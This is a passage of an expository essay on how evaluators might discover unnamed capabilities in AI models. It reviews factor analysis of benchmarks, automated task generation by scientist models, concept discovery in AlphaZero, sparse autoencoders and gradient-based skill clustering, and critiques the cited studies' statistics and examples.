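The fall from 92% to 64% is hard to interpret because the last figure comes from only four models. If four models had random scores on four benchmarks, the first component would still capture about 60% of the variance on average, because so few points tend to lie close to some line. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small for a significance test.

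His comparison of the two middle periods is somewhat better, with seven models in each. When he added GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%. A second component was significant in neither period. Seven models are still very few, and adding or dropping one could change the figure noticeably.

Later models beat earlier ones at nearly everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate if the sample covers several years. Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own correlations. To adjust for it, Krakauer took the 19 models with scores on all five benchmarks, fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time, and analysed how far each model lay above or below the line. The average correlation fell from 0.82 to 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%.

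Release date, like model size, therefore explains part of the general factor, but a large part remains after controlling for either one. Nobody has yet shown what explains the rest. It could be a common ability, overlapping training data, developers all working towards the same well-known benchmarks, or a combination of these.

### What the method cannot detect

Factor analysis can't reveal an ability that none of the benchmarks require, however many models are tested. This is its main limit for evaluators looking for unnamed capabilities, and it matters more to them than what the general factor is. The same limit kept face recognition out of theories of intelligence.

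Factor analysis will miss an ability that models do not differ in, even if the battery includes suitable tests. The ADeLe Team points out that when most models of a generation share a capability, it explains no variance, so the analysis doesn't extract it. The same happens when most models lack it. Human abilities are stable enough that psychologists can sample much the same population for decades. The population of models changes every few months, so an ability may go from too rare to form a factor to too common from one year to the next.

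Factor analysis has particular difficulty detecting an ability that only one model has, and a new ability will often appear first in a single model. Suppose 200 models have taken tests A and B, and their scores on the two tests are uncorrelated once the analyst has removed the general factor. A new model then scores three standard deviations above expectation on both tests because it has an ability that helps with each. The correlation is the average, over all the models, of the product of each model's two standardized deviations, so the new model raises it by about 3 × 3 ÷ 200 = 0.045. Chance alone typically shifts a correlation among 200 models by 0.07, so the analyst could not distinguish this increase from noise.

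A larger sample helps to reveal abilities in which many models differ, but it makes an ability that only one model has harder to detect. Among 4,395 models, the new model would add only 0.002, while chance variation would be about 0.015.

Hardy and colleagues explain that many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard are variants of a few base models, made by training them a little further, merging them with one another or compressing them to run on cheaper machines. These entries are therefore not independent subjects. If 4,000 entries consist of 40 base models with 100 near-copies each, the effective sample size is closer to 40 than 4,000. A quirk of one base model will then appear in 100 rows of the table, and can look like an ability that some models have and others lack.

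Hardy and colleagues estimated that the contributor's identity accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores and the model's architecture for about 4%. Ilić and Gignac discarded most of the entries to deal with the copies, while Kearns kept nearly all of the entries, so his very large sample is less informative than it looks. Commercial developers may add another bias by releasing only the models that did well in their own tests.

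The last problem is naming the factors, as it was with Swift's metal boxes. Burnell and colleagues needed an expert's labels to interpret their factors, and those labels came from a list of human abilities. If a model had an ability unlike any human ability, it would probably still be given the closest label on the list. Burnham's first attempt to name Claudiness was reasonable too, and he learned of the alternative only because a colleague recognised the models.

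The ADeLe Team concludes that researchers should stop trying to extract capabilities from the pattern of scores. It also objects to the Epoch Capabilities Index, because a model's position depends on which other models and benchmarks are in the database and because one number can't describe an uneven set of abilities. Its method, ADeLe, starts from 18 capabilities chosen in advance, such as attention, reasoning about one's own thinking, and knowledge of various sciences. Written guidelines specify how much of each capability a question demands. The team compares those demands with a model's record to build a profile of the model, which it uses to predict the model's success on other questions.

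ADeLe predicts a model's performance fairly well on kinds of task that were not used to build the model's profile. In pairs of such questions, one that the model answered correctly and one that it got wrong, ADeLe gives the correctly answered question a higher chance of success 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

ADeLe scores models on 18 predefined abilities, so its scales don't change with the set of models being analyzed, and evaluators don't have to work out what to call each factor. But its profiles leave out any ability beyond those 18, which makes ADeLe better suited to describing a model's known abilities than to discovering others.

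### Residuals as clues

A defender of factor analysis has a good reply to most of these objections, which is that the factors may be the least interesting part of the result. Once an analyst has a model of how the scores should behave, the scores that don't fit it need explaining. They can show evaluators where to look, even if they don't show what is there. Spearman used his data this way when he noticed that two Latin tests had more in common than general intelligence could account for.

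Hardy and colleagues did this kind of search systematically. They repeatedly drew random samples of questions, fitted each of their six structures, and checked which pairs of questions were still related after accounting for the factors. Some links persisted under every structure, and many joined questions from different benchmarks. They also shuffled the questions among the benchmarks at random, and their more flexible structures could still fit well. Benchmark names are therefore an incomplete guide to which questions belong together.

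Questions from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories, had less in common than the factor structures implied. Models that their contributors had set up to follow instructions tended to score higher on the IFEval factor and lower on the MuSR factor. Hardy and colleagues suggest that tuning a model to obey instructions may weaken its more flexible reasoning. An evaluator could test this by tuning copies of one base model to different degrees and giving each copy new questions of both kinds.

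Most leftover links between questions will have more ordinary explanations than an unnamed capability. Two questions may share a format that confuses the same models, or both may have leaked into the same training data. Hardy and colleagues regard the links mainly as a fault in the benchmarks. To find the cause of a link, an evaluator has to read the linked questions, propose what they share and write new ones that differ only in that feature.

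Removing the first component can also create negative correlations among the residuals. Krakauer removed it from his five benchmarks and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He took this as a sign of trade-offs, in which models get better at one skill by getting worse at another. But his first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's residuals must add up to nearly zero, and a model that is above expectation on one benchmark has to be below it on others. With five benchmarks of similar variance, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25.

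His positive correlations are more informative, because they go against that tendency. Competition mathematics and hard science questions still correlated at 0.59, and school arithmetic and programming at 0.53. These pairs may share something that the general component doesn't capture, although 19 models are too few to be sure.

Residuals can even help detect an ability that only one model has. In the example with tests A and B, the newcomer hardly changed the correlation, but its own row in the table is unusual. If the residuals are independent and normally distributed, the chance that a given model scores three standard deviations above expectation on two given tests is about 1 in 550,000. With 200 models and ten benchmarks, there are 9,000 combinations of a model and a pair of tests, so such a coincidence is still unlikely, and the evaluator should look at what the model did.

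Searching more combinations requires a stricter threshold. Kearns's table of 4,395 models and 19 tasks contains about 750,000 combinations of one model and two tasks, and one or two would pass by chance. Near-copies of a lucky model would also pass, making the chance result look like a real finding. The newcomer stands out only because tests A and B happened to reward its ability. If no existing question rewards that ability, the model's residuals will look ordinary, and evaluators will have to give it a new kind of task.

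## One model inventing tests for another

Writing new kinds of task by hand is slow, and people may not think of the right ones. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had a language model write the tasks instead, without giving it a list of abilities to cover. They call the model that invents the tasks the scientist and the model that attempts them the subject, and the same model can fill both roles.

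### How the loop works

The method keeps an archive of tasks, starting with trivial ones such as repeating "Hello, world!" exactly. In each round, the scientist model receives the code of one earlier task and short descriptions of others, and has to invent a new task. It writes a short Python program that holds the data for two versions of the task, turns the data into instructions, and scores an answer as 0 or 1. It also has to name the capability the task measures and estimate how hard the task would be for a person.

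In one arithmetic puzzle from the archive, the subject starts with 5, adds 3, multiplies by 2 and subtracts 4. The program for such a puzzle would store the starting number and the operations, prompt the subject for the final value, and compare the answer with 12. The subject tries the puzzle while the scientist is still working on it. The scientist sees the result and has up to five rounds to fix errors in the code, clear up ambiguous wording and adjust the difficulty. It may keep a task that the subject fails, as long as the task is sound.

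The puzzle then has to pass a novelty filter. An embedding model converts its description into a list of numbers, with similar descriptions getting similar numbers. The program uses these to find the five closest tasks in the archive, which for the arithmetic puzzle would probably be other calculations. OpenAI's GPT-4o compares the new task with these five and classifies it as "interestingly new" or not, based on its topic, its difficulty, the capability it tests and whether the subject model succeeded. A puzzle that the subject model unexpectedly fails can therefore count as new even if the archive already contains similar ones that the model solved.

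The subject gets five attempts at each task, reasoning step by step before it answers, and passes if at least three of them (60%) succeed. On the arithmetic puzzle GPT-4o answered 10, so the archive records a failure. The pass mark is low for tasks with few possible answers, because a model that guesses on a yes-or-no question has a 50% chance of passing. The loop also lacks a step like the one Harding and Sharadin recommend, in which an evaluator varies the input to check what the model is really doing.

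Some tasks have no single correct answer that a program could check. For these, the scoring part can send the answer to GPT-4o, which judges it and returns a yes or no. One example task is to write a short story of at least 200 words with a clear beginning, middle and end. GPT-4o checks all of these criteria, even the word count.

### The GPT-4o run

In the main experiment GPT-4o was both scientist and subject. It made 5,000 proposals, of which 1,330 passed the novelty filter. The run cost $450, or about $0.10 per proposal and $0.34 per task kept. A clustering program sorted the tasks into 25 groups, and GPT-4o named each group after reading the tasks in it. These are ten of the groups, with shortened names:

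| Group | Tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced mathematics | 31 | 54.8% |
| Puzzles in logic, language and geometry | 104 | 70.2% |
| Moving and transforming shapes | 51 | 74.5% |
| Interpreting data | 49 | 77.6% |
| Writing and debugging code | 60 | 95.0% |
| Poetry | 40 | 97.5% |
| Dialogue and emotional situations | 61 | 100% |
| Legal texts and contracts | 41 | 100% |
| Metaphors and analogies | 34 | 100% |
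| Recipes | 32 | 100% |

GPT-4o succeeded on about 89% of the tasks across all 25 groups. It did worst on tasks whose answers are usually either right or wrong, and scored perfectly on several kinds of writing that only a judge can assess. GPT-4o may really be better at writing contracts than at mathematics, but a lenient judge would produce the same pattern.

To check the scoring, Lu and colleagues paid people who had experience with language models to review a sample of the tasks. The reviewers considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic judge's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers agreed with theirs with an F1 score of 0.86. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the judge passes most of the answers that people pass and few of the others. But a lenient judge can also score well on ordinary F1. If people passed three quarters of the answers, a judge that passed everything would score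 0.86. Lu and colleagues describe their F1 figures as class-balanced, which should reduce this effect, but they still found the judge slightly too generous.

The automatic judge and the human reviewers agreed less often on tasks that people rated very difficult. As difficulty rose, the success rate hardly changed according to the judge but fell steeply according to the reviewers. The reviewers had at most two minutes per task, so they may have made mistakes on the hard ones too. This seriously weakens the method for finding new abilities, because the most surprising successes should be on hard tasks, where neither the judge nor the reviewers are reliable.

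The judge could also be too strict. It rejected a correct volume for a cone with its top cut off, 490π/3, and the correct solutions of a quadratic equation, 1 and −2.5. The cone task called for detailed working, but the program passed on only what GPT-4o wrote after the word "Answer", so the judge may have received none.

At the end of the run, the filter was still accepting about a fifth of proposals. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the search had not yet covered everything GPT-4o can do. They are probably right, although the filter compares task descriptions, and two tasks with different descriptions may need the same ability. Three shorter runs of 500 proposals each produced similar collections of tasks, so the method is fairly repeatable, but runs with the same scientist may also miss the same things.

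### Did it find an unnamed capability?

The published results include no ability that people lacked a concept for. Each of the 25 groups concerns something people already teach, practise or test, such as poetry, law, music or programming. Some of the tasks probably have no established benchmark, including one that asks for the rules of a new card game. The run filled such gaps cheaply, but evaluators already knew what the missing abilities were. Harding and Sharadin's example of organising one person's calendar is a gap of the same kind.

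A new ability might still be hidden in an individual result, so Lu and colleagues looked for surprising ones. The people in their survey called 37% of the results surprising, which was too many to be useful. The researchers then asked the model to predict what people would find surprising, but it often picked trivial successes and missed interesting failures. In the end they chose examples by hand from the many possible signals the method had produced.

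The best-known success that Lu and colleagues report is a logic puzzle with 17 clues about five neighbours and their houses, drinks and pets. They call it a novel variant of "Einstein's riddle" that they could not find online, but the four clues they print suggest a familiar version. The first two only set the scene, for example by saying that the five houses have different colours. The last two also end a 15-clue riddle that GPT-4o set for another model, which is the widely circulated version in which somebody keeps a fish. Adding two scene-setting sentences to those 15 clues would make 17. The solved riddle in the appendix is a different one, about a zebra, and it matches a puzzle printed in *Life International* in 1962 almost word for word. GPT-4o could have reasoned its way to both answers or remembered them.

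Some of the other examples are doubtful as well. GPT-4o had to reverse the order of the words in "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", capitalise each word and then replace "dog" with "cat". It left "Dog" in place, which Lu and colleagues count as a failure to follow simple instructions. But the second step had already changed "dog" to "Dog", so a program that followed the steps literally would give the same answer.

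A supposed success in spatial reasoning has the opposite problem. The task describes an object from the front, side and top. Read literally, the front view makes it 7 units tall (a square of 4 with a triangle of 3 on top), while the side view makes it 5. No object fits both views, yet GPT-4o got credit for describing a pyramid.

GPT-4o did get the arithmetic wrong, since the answer should have been 12. This was useful to learn, but benchmarks such as GSM8K already tested multi-step arithmetic. The method found a weakness in a known ability, which is easier than finding an unknown ability because the evaluator already knows what success would look like.

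### Other scientists and subjects

Lu and colleagues also tried Llama3-8B, a small model from Meta, as the subject. On the 1,330 tasks written for GPT-4o, it could do little that GPT-4o could not. They then had GPT-4o write new tasks for Llama3-8B, and the filter kept 1,395. Llama3-8B solved only 28% of the puzzles among these, and on one logic riddle it repeated the same deduction until it ran out of space. GPT-4o's training data ended before Meta released Llama3-8B, so GPT-4o could not have read about these failures. A scientist model can therefore discover facts that are not in its training text about a subject, even if it describes them in familiar terms.

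Changing the scientist model had a larger effect on the kinds of tasks generated. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing tasks for GPT-4o, the same filter kept 2,873 of 5,000, which fell into 46 groups with names such as "Quantum-Inspired Linguistic Models and Applications". One task asked for a language suited to an underwater species that perceives its surroundings by echolocation. Such tasks are unlike those in ordinary benchmarks, but Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they are extremely hard to score. They recommend using several scientist models because each explores different kinds of tasks.

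In some of the examples Lu and colleagues print, the answer doesn't match the task. One task asks for a cipher made of colour words, but the answer uses animal names, and they list it as a failure. Another asks for a sentence in the invented language Lojban, but the answer is in Ithkuil, a different invented language. A third asks for a language for an echolocating species, but the answer is for a different species. They list both of these as successes. The answers may belong to the other version of each task, in which case the cipher failure is not evidence of anything. If they are the real answers, the judge passed two that were plainly wrong.

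### Choosing what to test next

Automated Capability Discovery tests whatever the scientist model proposes. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) introduced a more systematic method, Active learning for Capability Evaluation. The scientist model, OpenAI's o4-mini, divided mathematics into 10 areas and 78 capabilities, such as factoring expressions, and wrote 8,529 problems with solutions. The scores showed differences between models that an overall average would hide. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini was slightly better at geometry and probability, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was better at linear algebra and differential equations.

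Testing every capability is expensive, so the method predicts some scores from others. An embedding model places each capability on a map, with related ones close together. A Gaussian process, a statistical method for estimating a smooth surface from a few points, then predicts the score everywhere on the map and says how uncertain each prediction is. It commonly measures how strongly two points are related by

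k = exp(−d² / 2l²)

where d is the distance between them and l sets how quickly the relation fades. If the uncertainty starts at 1 everywhere and the evaluator measures one capability exactly, the uncertainty at distance d falls to 1 − k². That is 0.22 at half of l, 0.63 at l and 0.98 at twice l, so a test is informative about its neighbours and says almost nothing about distant capabilities.

Afkanpour and colleagues compared two rules for choosing the next test. One picks the capability with the most uncertain prediction. The other picks the test that should most reduce the average uncertainty over the whole map. Both improved the predictions at a similar rate, but the second reduced uncertainty faster.

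This saves money, but it is poorly suited to finding an unexpected ability because it assumes that related capabilities have similar scores. If a model is bad at everything around one untested capability, the Gaussian process will predict with little uncertainty that it is bad at that one too, and the evaluator will test something else. As long as l and the other settings stay fixed, the uncertainty also depends on where the tests were and not on their results, so a surprising score doesn't lead to more tests nearby. Afkanpour and colleagues mention a different rule for finding what a model excels at, which favours places where the predicted score plus the uncertainty is high. This rule could still miss an isolated ability among weak ones.

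Afkanpour and colleagues checked the problems more thoroughly than a survey would, working through 180 of them by hand. They found that o4-mini's solutions were wrong in only eight. A second pass by o4-mini caught seven of the eight errors but also rejected 14 correct solutions. The researchers also found that many problems testing the same capability were too similar. They had o4-mini generate all 78 capabilities before testing began. They hope to generate new ones during the search by translating empty points on the map back into words, but have not yet done so.

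### Evolving the subjects as well

Both of these methods change the tests but keep the same model being tested. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) describes AC/DC, a method that changes both the tests and the models. It starts with three versions of one base model, typically one specialised in code, one in mathematics and one in general instructions. It creates new models by mixing the parameter changes that specialised each version, and sometimes adds random variation.

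A scientist model writes new tasks, making them harder or easier depending on how many current models succeed. It has to attempt each of its own tasks, which helps it find faults. The program also discards tasks that no model solves. This removes many broken tasks, but it may also remove tasks that only a later model could have solved, where a new ability would first appear.

AC/DC records each model's results as a string of ones and zeros, with one digit per task. It favours models that solve tasks on which higher-scoring models fail. This is the most promising part of the method for detecting unnamed capabilities, because evaluators can use the pattern of results to spot an unusual model before anyone has named its capability. In one group of eight models, for instance, one that was not the best overall could answer chemistry questions that the other seven could not.

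Dai and colleagues measure a group of models by its coverage, the share of questions that at least one of them answers correctly. Averaged over four families of base models, eight evolved models covered 10.2 percentage points more than a single, much larger model, and 3.0 points more than GPT-4o. But the group had eight attempts at each question, while each large model had only one. On a question with four options, eight independent random guesses would include the right answer 90% of the time.

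The fairer comparison is with one ordinary small model answering eight times, which the evolved models beat by an average of 2.0 points. When Dai and colleagues selected a single answer from each group of eight, the evolved models scored 7.2 points below GPT-4o. Some successes may also reflect brevity rather than new knowledge. AC/DC had favoured models that could answer within 512 tokens (pieces of words), and in a physics example most of the competing models exceeded the test's 1,024-token limit.

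There is better evidence that the tasks were new. Three experts reviewed 47 of them alongside 49 benchmark questions. They considered 97.8% of the new tasks correct. They also considered 68.9% unlike standard benchmarks and 37.8% creative, compared with 10.2% and 6.1% of the benchmark questions. However, an unusual task doesn't necessarily require an unusual ability. Dai and colleagues also acknowledge that the search is limited because the scientist model never changes and mixing models mostly recombines what the original ones could do.

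### Tests for agents

These three methods mostly set questions that a model answers in text. Agents, which carry out long tasks with software, are harder to test because the evaluator has to check what they did. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates tasks in programs such as web browsers and spreadsheets. After each round, the system uses records of the agents' attempts to write harder tasks, or tasks that use other features of the software. It can also look for one agent's limits by raising the difficulty after a clear success and lowering it after a clear failure.

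The system checks results by inspecting the state of the software, for example whether a file contains the right values. One model writes the checks and another works out a correct end state without seeing them, and each then reviews the other's work. The system records any requirement it can't verify. The finished checks agreed with human verdicts 84.0% of the time.

Between the first round and the fourth, the average score of five agents fell from 60.6 to 47.5, while the number of combinations of features and operations that the tasks covered grew to 3.65 times what it was. Kimi-K2.6 fully solved 89% of the original tasks but only 19% of those in the fourth round. The system can keep a test from becoming too easy. But it measures coverage against a list of software features and describes difficulty along seven dimensions chosen in advance, such as precision and following a procedure. It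 is therefore likely to find new combinations of known demands, but it cannot add an eighth dimension.

Other work from 2026 suggests that people still need to supervise such systems. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that automatically generating the criteria and code for an agent's evaluation was not reliable without intervention. *OpenSkillEval* (2026), which generates tests in five fixed categories, had four researchers review a sample of 100. Its judge model's scores also correlated at 0.855 with those of a model from another family. This agreement suggests that chance errors are limited, but two models that learned from similar text may overlook the same flaws.

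### Can a model test for what it has no concept of?

There is a general objection to all these methods, which goes as follows:

1. A scientist model can propose only tasks that it can describe.
2. To describe a task, it needs a concept of the ability that the task requires.
3. It can score only answers that it, or a judge model, can recognise as right.
4. Its concepts come from its training text, so it has none for an ability that nobody has thought of.

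If all four premises are true, the scientist can never find an unnamed capability. The first is true, since every task consists of words or code. The fourth is roughly true of current systems. *Principle-Evolvable Scientific Discovery via Uncertainty Minimization* (2026) similarly argues that AI agents for scientific research largely stay within what they learned in training or can look up.

The second premise is false. Hahn designed his wire test for bats using the concepts of a wire, a bat and a collision, with no concept of echolocation. Similarly, a scientist model can combine familiar materials into a task that happens to require an ability it has no concept of. The 1,330 tasks from the GPT-4o run can form about 880,000 pairs. At nine cents each, one proposal for every pair would cost roughly $80,000, which a large developer could easily afford. There are about 390 million possible groups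 of three, so searching those would need some guidance. Lu and colleagues did not explore many such combinations with GPT-4o, and they instructed the scientist not to put too many concepts into one task.

The third premise fails whenever a program can check the answer. Someone who can't fill in a magic square can still add up its rows, columns and diagonals. Evaluators can also test a model on a fact they know but have hidden from it. Suppose a company removes the names from 200 old complaints by 20 employees, and the subject model has to match each complaint to its writer using the employees' other emails. If each employee wrote 10 of the complaints, guessing would get about 10 right, give or take 3. A model that gets 40 right has an ability that needs explaining, even if neither the scientist nor any judge could have matched any of them.

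Answers of this kind depend on real-world records, which Automated Capability Discovery did not have. Lu and colleagues told the scientist not to download data or open files. This was a sensible safety measure, but it meant the scientist had to make up all the material in its tasks. It could write 20 complaints in 20 styles, but they would differ only in ways it could imitate. A scientist with access to real records could hide each column of a table in turn and ask the subject to predict it from the rest, without knowing which predictions should be possible.

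The objection is therefore wrong about what these methods could find, but it explains well what they have found so far. The scientist chooses tasks it judges promising, the filter keeps those GPT-4o judges interesting, and every task enters the archive under the name of a familiar capability. The model that matched the complaints might be recorded as scoring 20% on a capability such as "text analysis", which would look like a failure to anyone who did not compare it with the 5% expected from guessing. A program could make that comparison and flag the result, but someone would still have to work out which features of the emails identified the writers.

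## Searching inside the model

A test may show that a model can match anonymous complaints to their writers, but not how it does so. Evaluators with access to the model itself can look for the answer in its internal activity. A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, that the next layer uses. If the network has learned something people have no name for, it may appear as a recurring pattern in these numbers. Searching for such patterns requires no list of abilities and, unlike factor analysis, can work on a single model.

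### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a chess program from Google DeepMind that learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. Its network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a search procedure uses it to explore how the game might continue. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched the network for concepts that chess players already had and found many (*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*). Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that were new to players (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*).

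The researchers treated a concept as a direction, given by a vector v, in the activations of one layer. The dot product v · z measures how strongly the concept is present in a chess position with activations z. To find concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in training, they picked positions in which two versions of the program disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 Elo points apart, so the stronger one would score about 61% against the weaker.

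For each position, the search supplies the line of play that AlphaZero prefers and several weaker lines. Schut and colleagues looked for the vector whose entries had the smallest total size, ignoring signs, such that at every step t

v · z_t⁺ ≥ v · z_t⁻

where z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from a weaker one. The concept has to be at least as present throughout the plan AlphaZero chose as in the plans it rejected. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality points the other way. A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition as written, so it has to include some margin.) Keeping the total small sets most entries to zero, which strips out irrelevant information. No human labels enter the calculation.

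This produced many vectors, which Schut and colleagues filtered twice. They first tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept. This student agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions that exemplified the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. They kept a concept only if the student improved more than it did after training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which removed 97.6% of the vectors.

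To filter for novelty, Schut and colleagues ran the network on grandmasters' games and on AlphaZero's own, and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's directions always rebuilt it more accurately than the same number of directions from the grandmasters' games. This second filter removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 2 vectors in 100 passed both. The measure is reasonable, but it detects what is missing from people's games, and players may understand an idea they rarely get to use.

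The surviving concepts had no names, so the team taught them through puzzles. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first tried about a dozen positions each, with four positions per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new positions based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
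| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero first put it on g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop. If the pawn had not moved, the same sacrifice would have lost. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the lesson and two of the four afterwards.

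The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the spread of gains and losses across the 13 concepts implies a standard error of at least 0.3. The result is still encouraging but much less certain.

The grandmasters also had no control group. The student network had to learn more from a concept's positions than from random ones, but no grandmasters studied random positions. They may have learned only to expect strange answers in these puzzles. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but argue that players at this level look for unobvious moves anyway. Teaching the grandmasters one concept and testing them on another would have settled the matter.

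### What chess makes easy

Schut and colleagues could confirm a concept without being able to say what it was, mainly because chess has right answers. AlphaZero's search ranks alternative plans, and the team used these rankings both to find concept vectors, by contrasting better plans with worse ones, and to supply the puzzle solutions. Games have winners, so AlphaZero's rating is good reason to trust its judgement even when a world champion disagrees. Players have also recorded their games for centuries, and these records give a fair estimate of what people already know.

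A hospital that suspected a model had learned something new about a disease would have much less to work with. It might have to follow patients for years to find out whether this was correct, and it would have no complete record of what doctors already know. It would probably also lack earlier versions of the model to use as students, since developers seldom release them.

The researchers already knew that AlphaZero could play superhuman chess, so they knew which activity to examine. The study divided that ability into parts nobody had named, which is easier than discovering an ability nobody suspected. Evaluators studying a model that works with every kind of text need a method that can cover all those kinds.

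### Sparse autoencoders

Most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, so looking at them one at a time doesn't clearly show which concepts the model represents. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if few of the concepts occur together. Suppose a layer with two neurons has to keep track of law, cooking and football. It could represent law as (1, 0), cooking as (−0.5, 0.87) and football as (−0.5, −0.87), three arrows spread evenly around a circle. The first neuron responds to all three topics, so it has no single meaning. Principal component analysis couldn't give each topic its own component, because two neurons have at most two components.

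A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features out of a large learned set. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain the training. The autoencoder turns activations x into a longer list of feature values z, and turns z back into an approximation x̂. Training minimises

‖x̂ − x‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

The first term penalises inaccurate copies. The second penalises using many features, and λ sets how heavily. In the example, the activations (−1, 1.74) equal two units of cooking. They also equal three units of cooking plus one each of law and football, because the three arrows add to zero. The penalty is 2λ for the first description and 5λ for the second, so training favours the simpler one.

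Real autoencoders have thousands or millions of features, too many for people to interpret by hand. A language model therefore reads texts on which a feature is strong and texts on which it is weak, and writes a label for the difference. Researchers can check the label by having a model mark new texts for the concept and comparing the marks with the feature's values. Peng and colleagues list labels such as "Byzantine Empire", "Meningitis symptoms" and "Can't answer". *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) applies the method to networks that control robots, and reports that many features keep one meaning in new episodes. Some, for example, turn on when a gripper is about to close on a bowl.

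By 2025 researchers doubted the value of sparse autoencoders. In one evaluation, classifiers for 113 known concepts, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, did no better with an autoencoder's features than with the original activations. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give the method lower priority. Peng and colleagues reply that these were the wrong tasks, because people can use simpler tools for concepts they already have, and autoencoders are valuable for listing concepts that nobody specified.

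This is a good defence, but "unknown" has a weaker meaning here than evaluators need. Peng and colleagues explain that the concept may be familiar once the researcher sees it. For instance, a researcher who already knows what surprise is might learn that it predicts clicks on headlines. The method helps people find the relevant concept in a list, which is most of what they need when a known ability has gone untested, but it does not by itself supply a concept that people lack.

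### Features that no benchmark exercises

Evaluators can use an autoencoder's feature list to check what a benchmark covers. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) run a model on every question in a benchmark and record how strongly each feature responds, averaged over the words. A feature's coverage is its total response divided by the average feature's total, so 1 is average and a value near 0 means the benchmark barely activates the feature.

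They also calculate how well the model does on questions that involve each feature:

score = Σ mᵢ sᵢ / Σ sᵢ

Here mᵢ is the model's mark on question i, from 0 to 1, and sᵢ is the feature's response to that question. If a feature responds at 0.8 to a question the model got right and at 0.2 to one it got wrong, the score is 0.8.

Bohacek and colleagues tried this on five small open models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek families. Their main results are for Llama 3.1 8B, whose autoencoder has more than 45,000 features, and for ten benchmarks covering facts, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. Coverage was very uneven, and discussion of Premier League football was among the ten best-covered features. Nine of the ten benchmarks missed at least 30% of the features, though most benchmarks don't need to cover them all.

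Together, the ten benchmarks missed 314 features, about 1%. Many of these concern the assistant's own conduct, such as explaining its limitations or why it needs more information, and others concern law and regulation. Analyses of single benchmarks found more gaps. SWE-Bench, a test of fixing real software, barely covers compilers or computer security, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, misses the Cuban Missile Crisis.

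The scores are harder to interpret. Llama did worst on features for palindromes, the plus sign, dates and cooking times, and politely rejecting inappropriate requests. Bohacek and colleagues take the overlap with known weaknesses as support for the method, and treat a low score on features for intuitive understanding as a new finding. But as they acknowledge, a feature that happens to respond to hard questions will get a low score regardless of what the model is weak at. The refusal result needs particular care because it shows that the model gave wrong answers to questions whose text set off the feature, not that it failed to turn down requests politely.

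The scores hardly changed across 100 trials in which the team dropped a random fifth of the questions. The team also repeated the analysis of Llama with features from Gemma, a different model, and found similar themes. They present this as robustness, but it also suggests that the method mostly describes the text of the benchmarks. If another model's features give much the same results, those results probably don't reveal abilities that only Llama has.

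The list of missing features is the more useful result for evaluators because it shows where new tests are needed. But even a benchmark suite that covered every feature could miss an ability. For example, a model that identifies anonymous writers might rely on features for commas, spelling and politeness. Ordinary benchmarks activate all of these constantly but never require the model to combine them.

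### Grouping examples by what they teach

Another method uses gradients to look for skills. A gradient lists how every parameter should change to improve a prediction, and a computer calculates one after each prediction in training. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), by Michaud and colleagues, proposes that a language model consists of many separate skills, called quanta, each with its own module in the network. Two predictions should then have similar gradients if they use the same module, but not if they use different ones.

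The method measures the similarity of every pair of gradients by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. A clustering program then groups predictions whose gradients are similar. In a network with three parameters, for example, the gradients (3, 4, 0) and (6, 8, 0) have a cosine of 1, so their predictions would be grouped together. The gradient (0, 0, 5) has a cosine of 0 with both, so its prediction would go in another group.

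Clustering predictions by their gradients assumes that each prediction depends on only one skill, which Michaud and colleagues call "likely unrealistic". To get the tens digit of 47 + 38, for example, a model has to add 4 and 3 and carry the 1 from 7 + 8. If digit addition has the gradient (3, 4, 0) and carrying has (0, 0, 5), the combined gradient is (3, 4, 5), which has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each of them. The clustering program has to put the prediction in one skill's group, which hides that the prediction also depends on the other skill.

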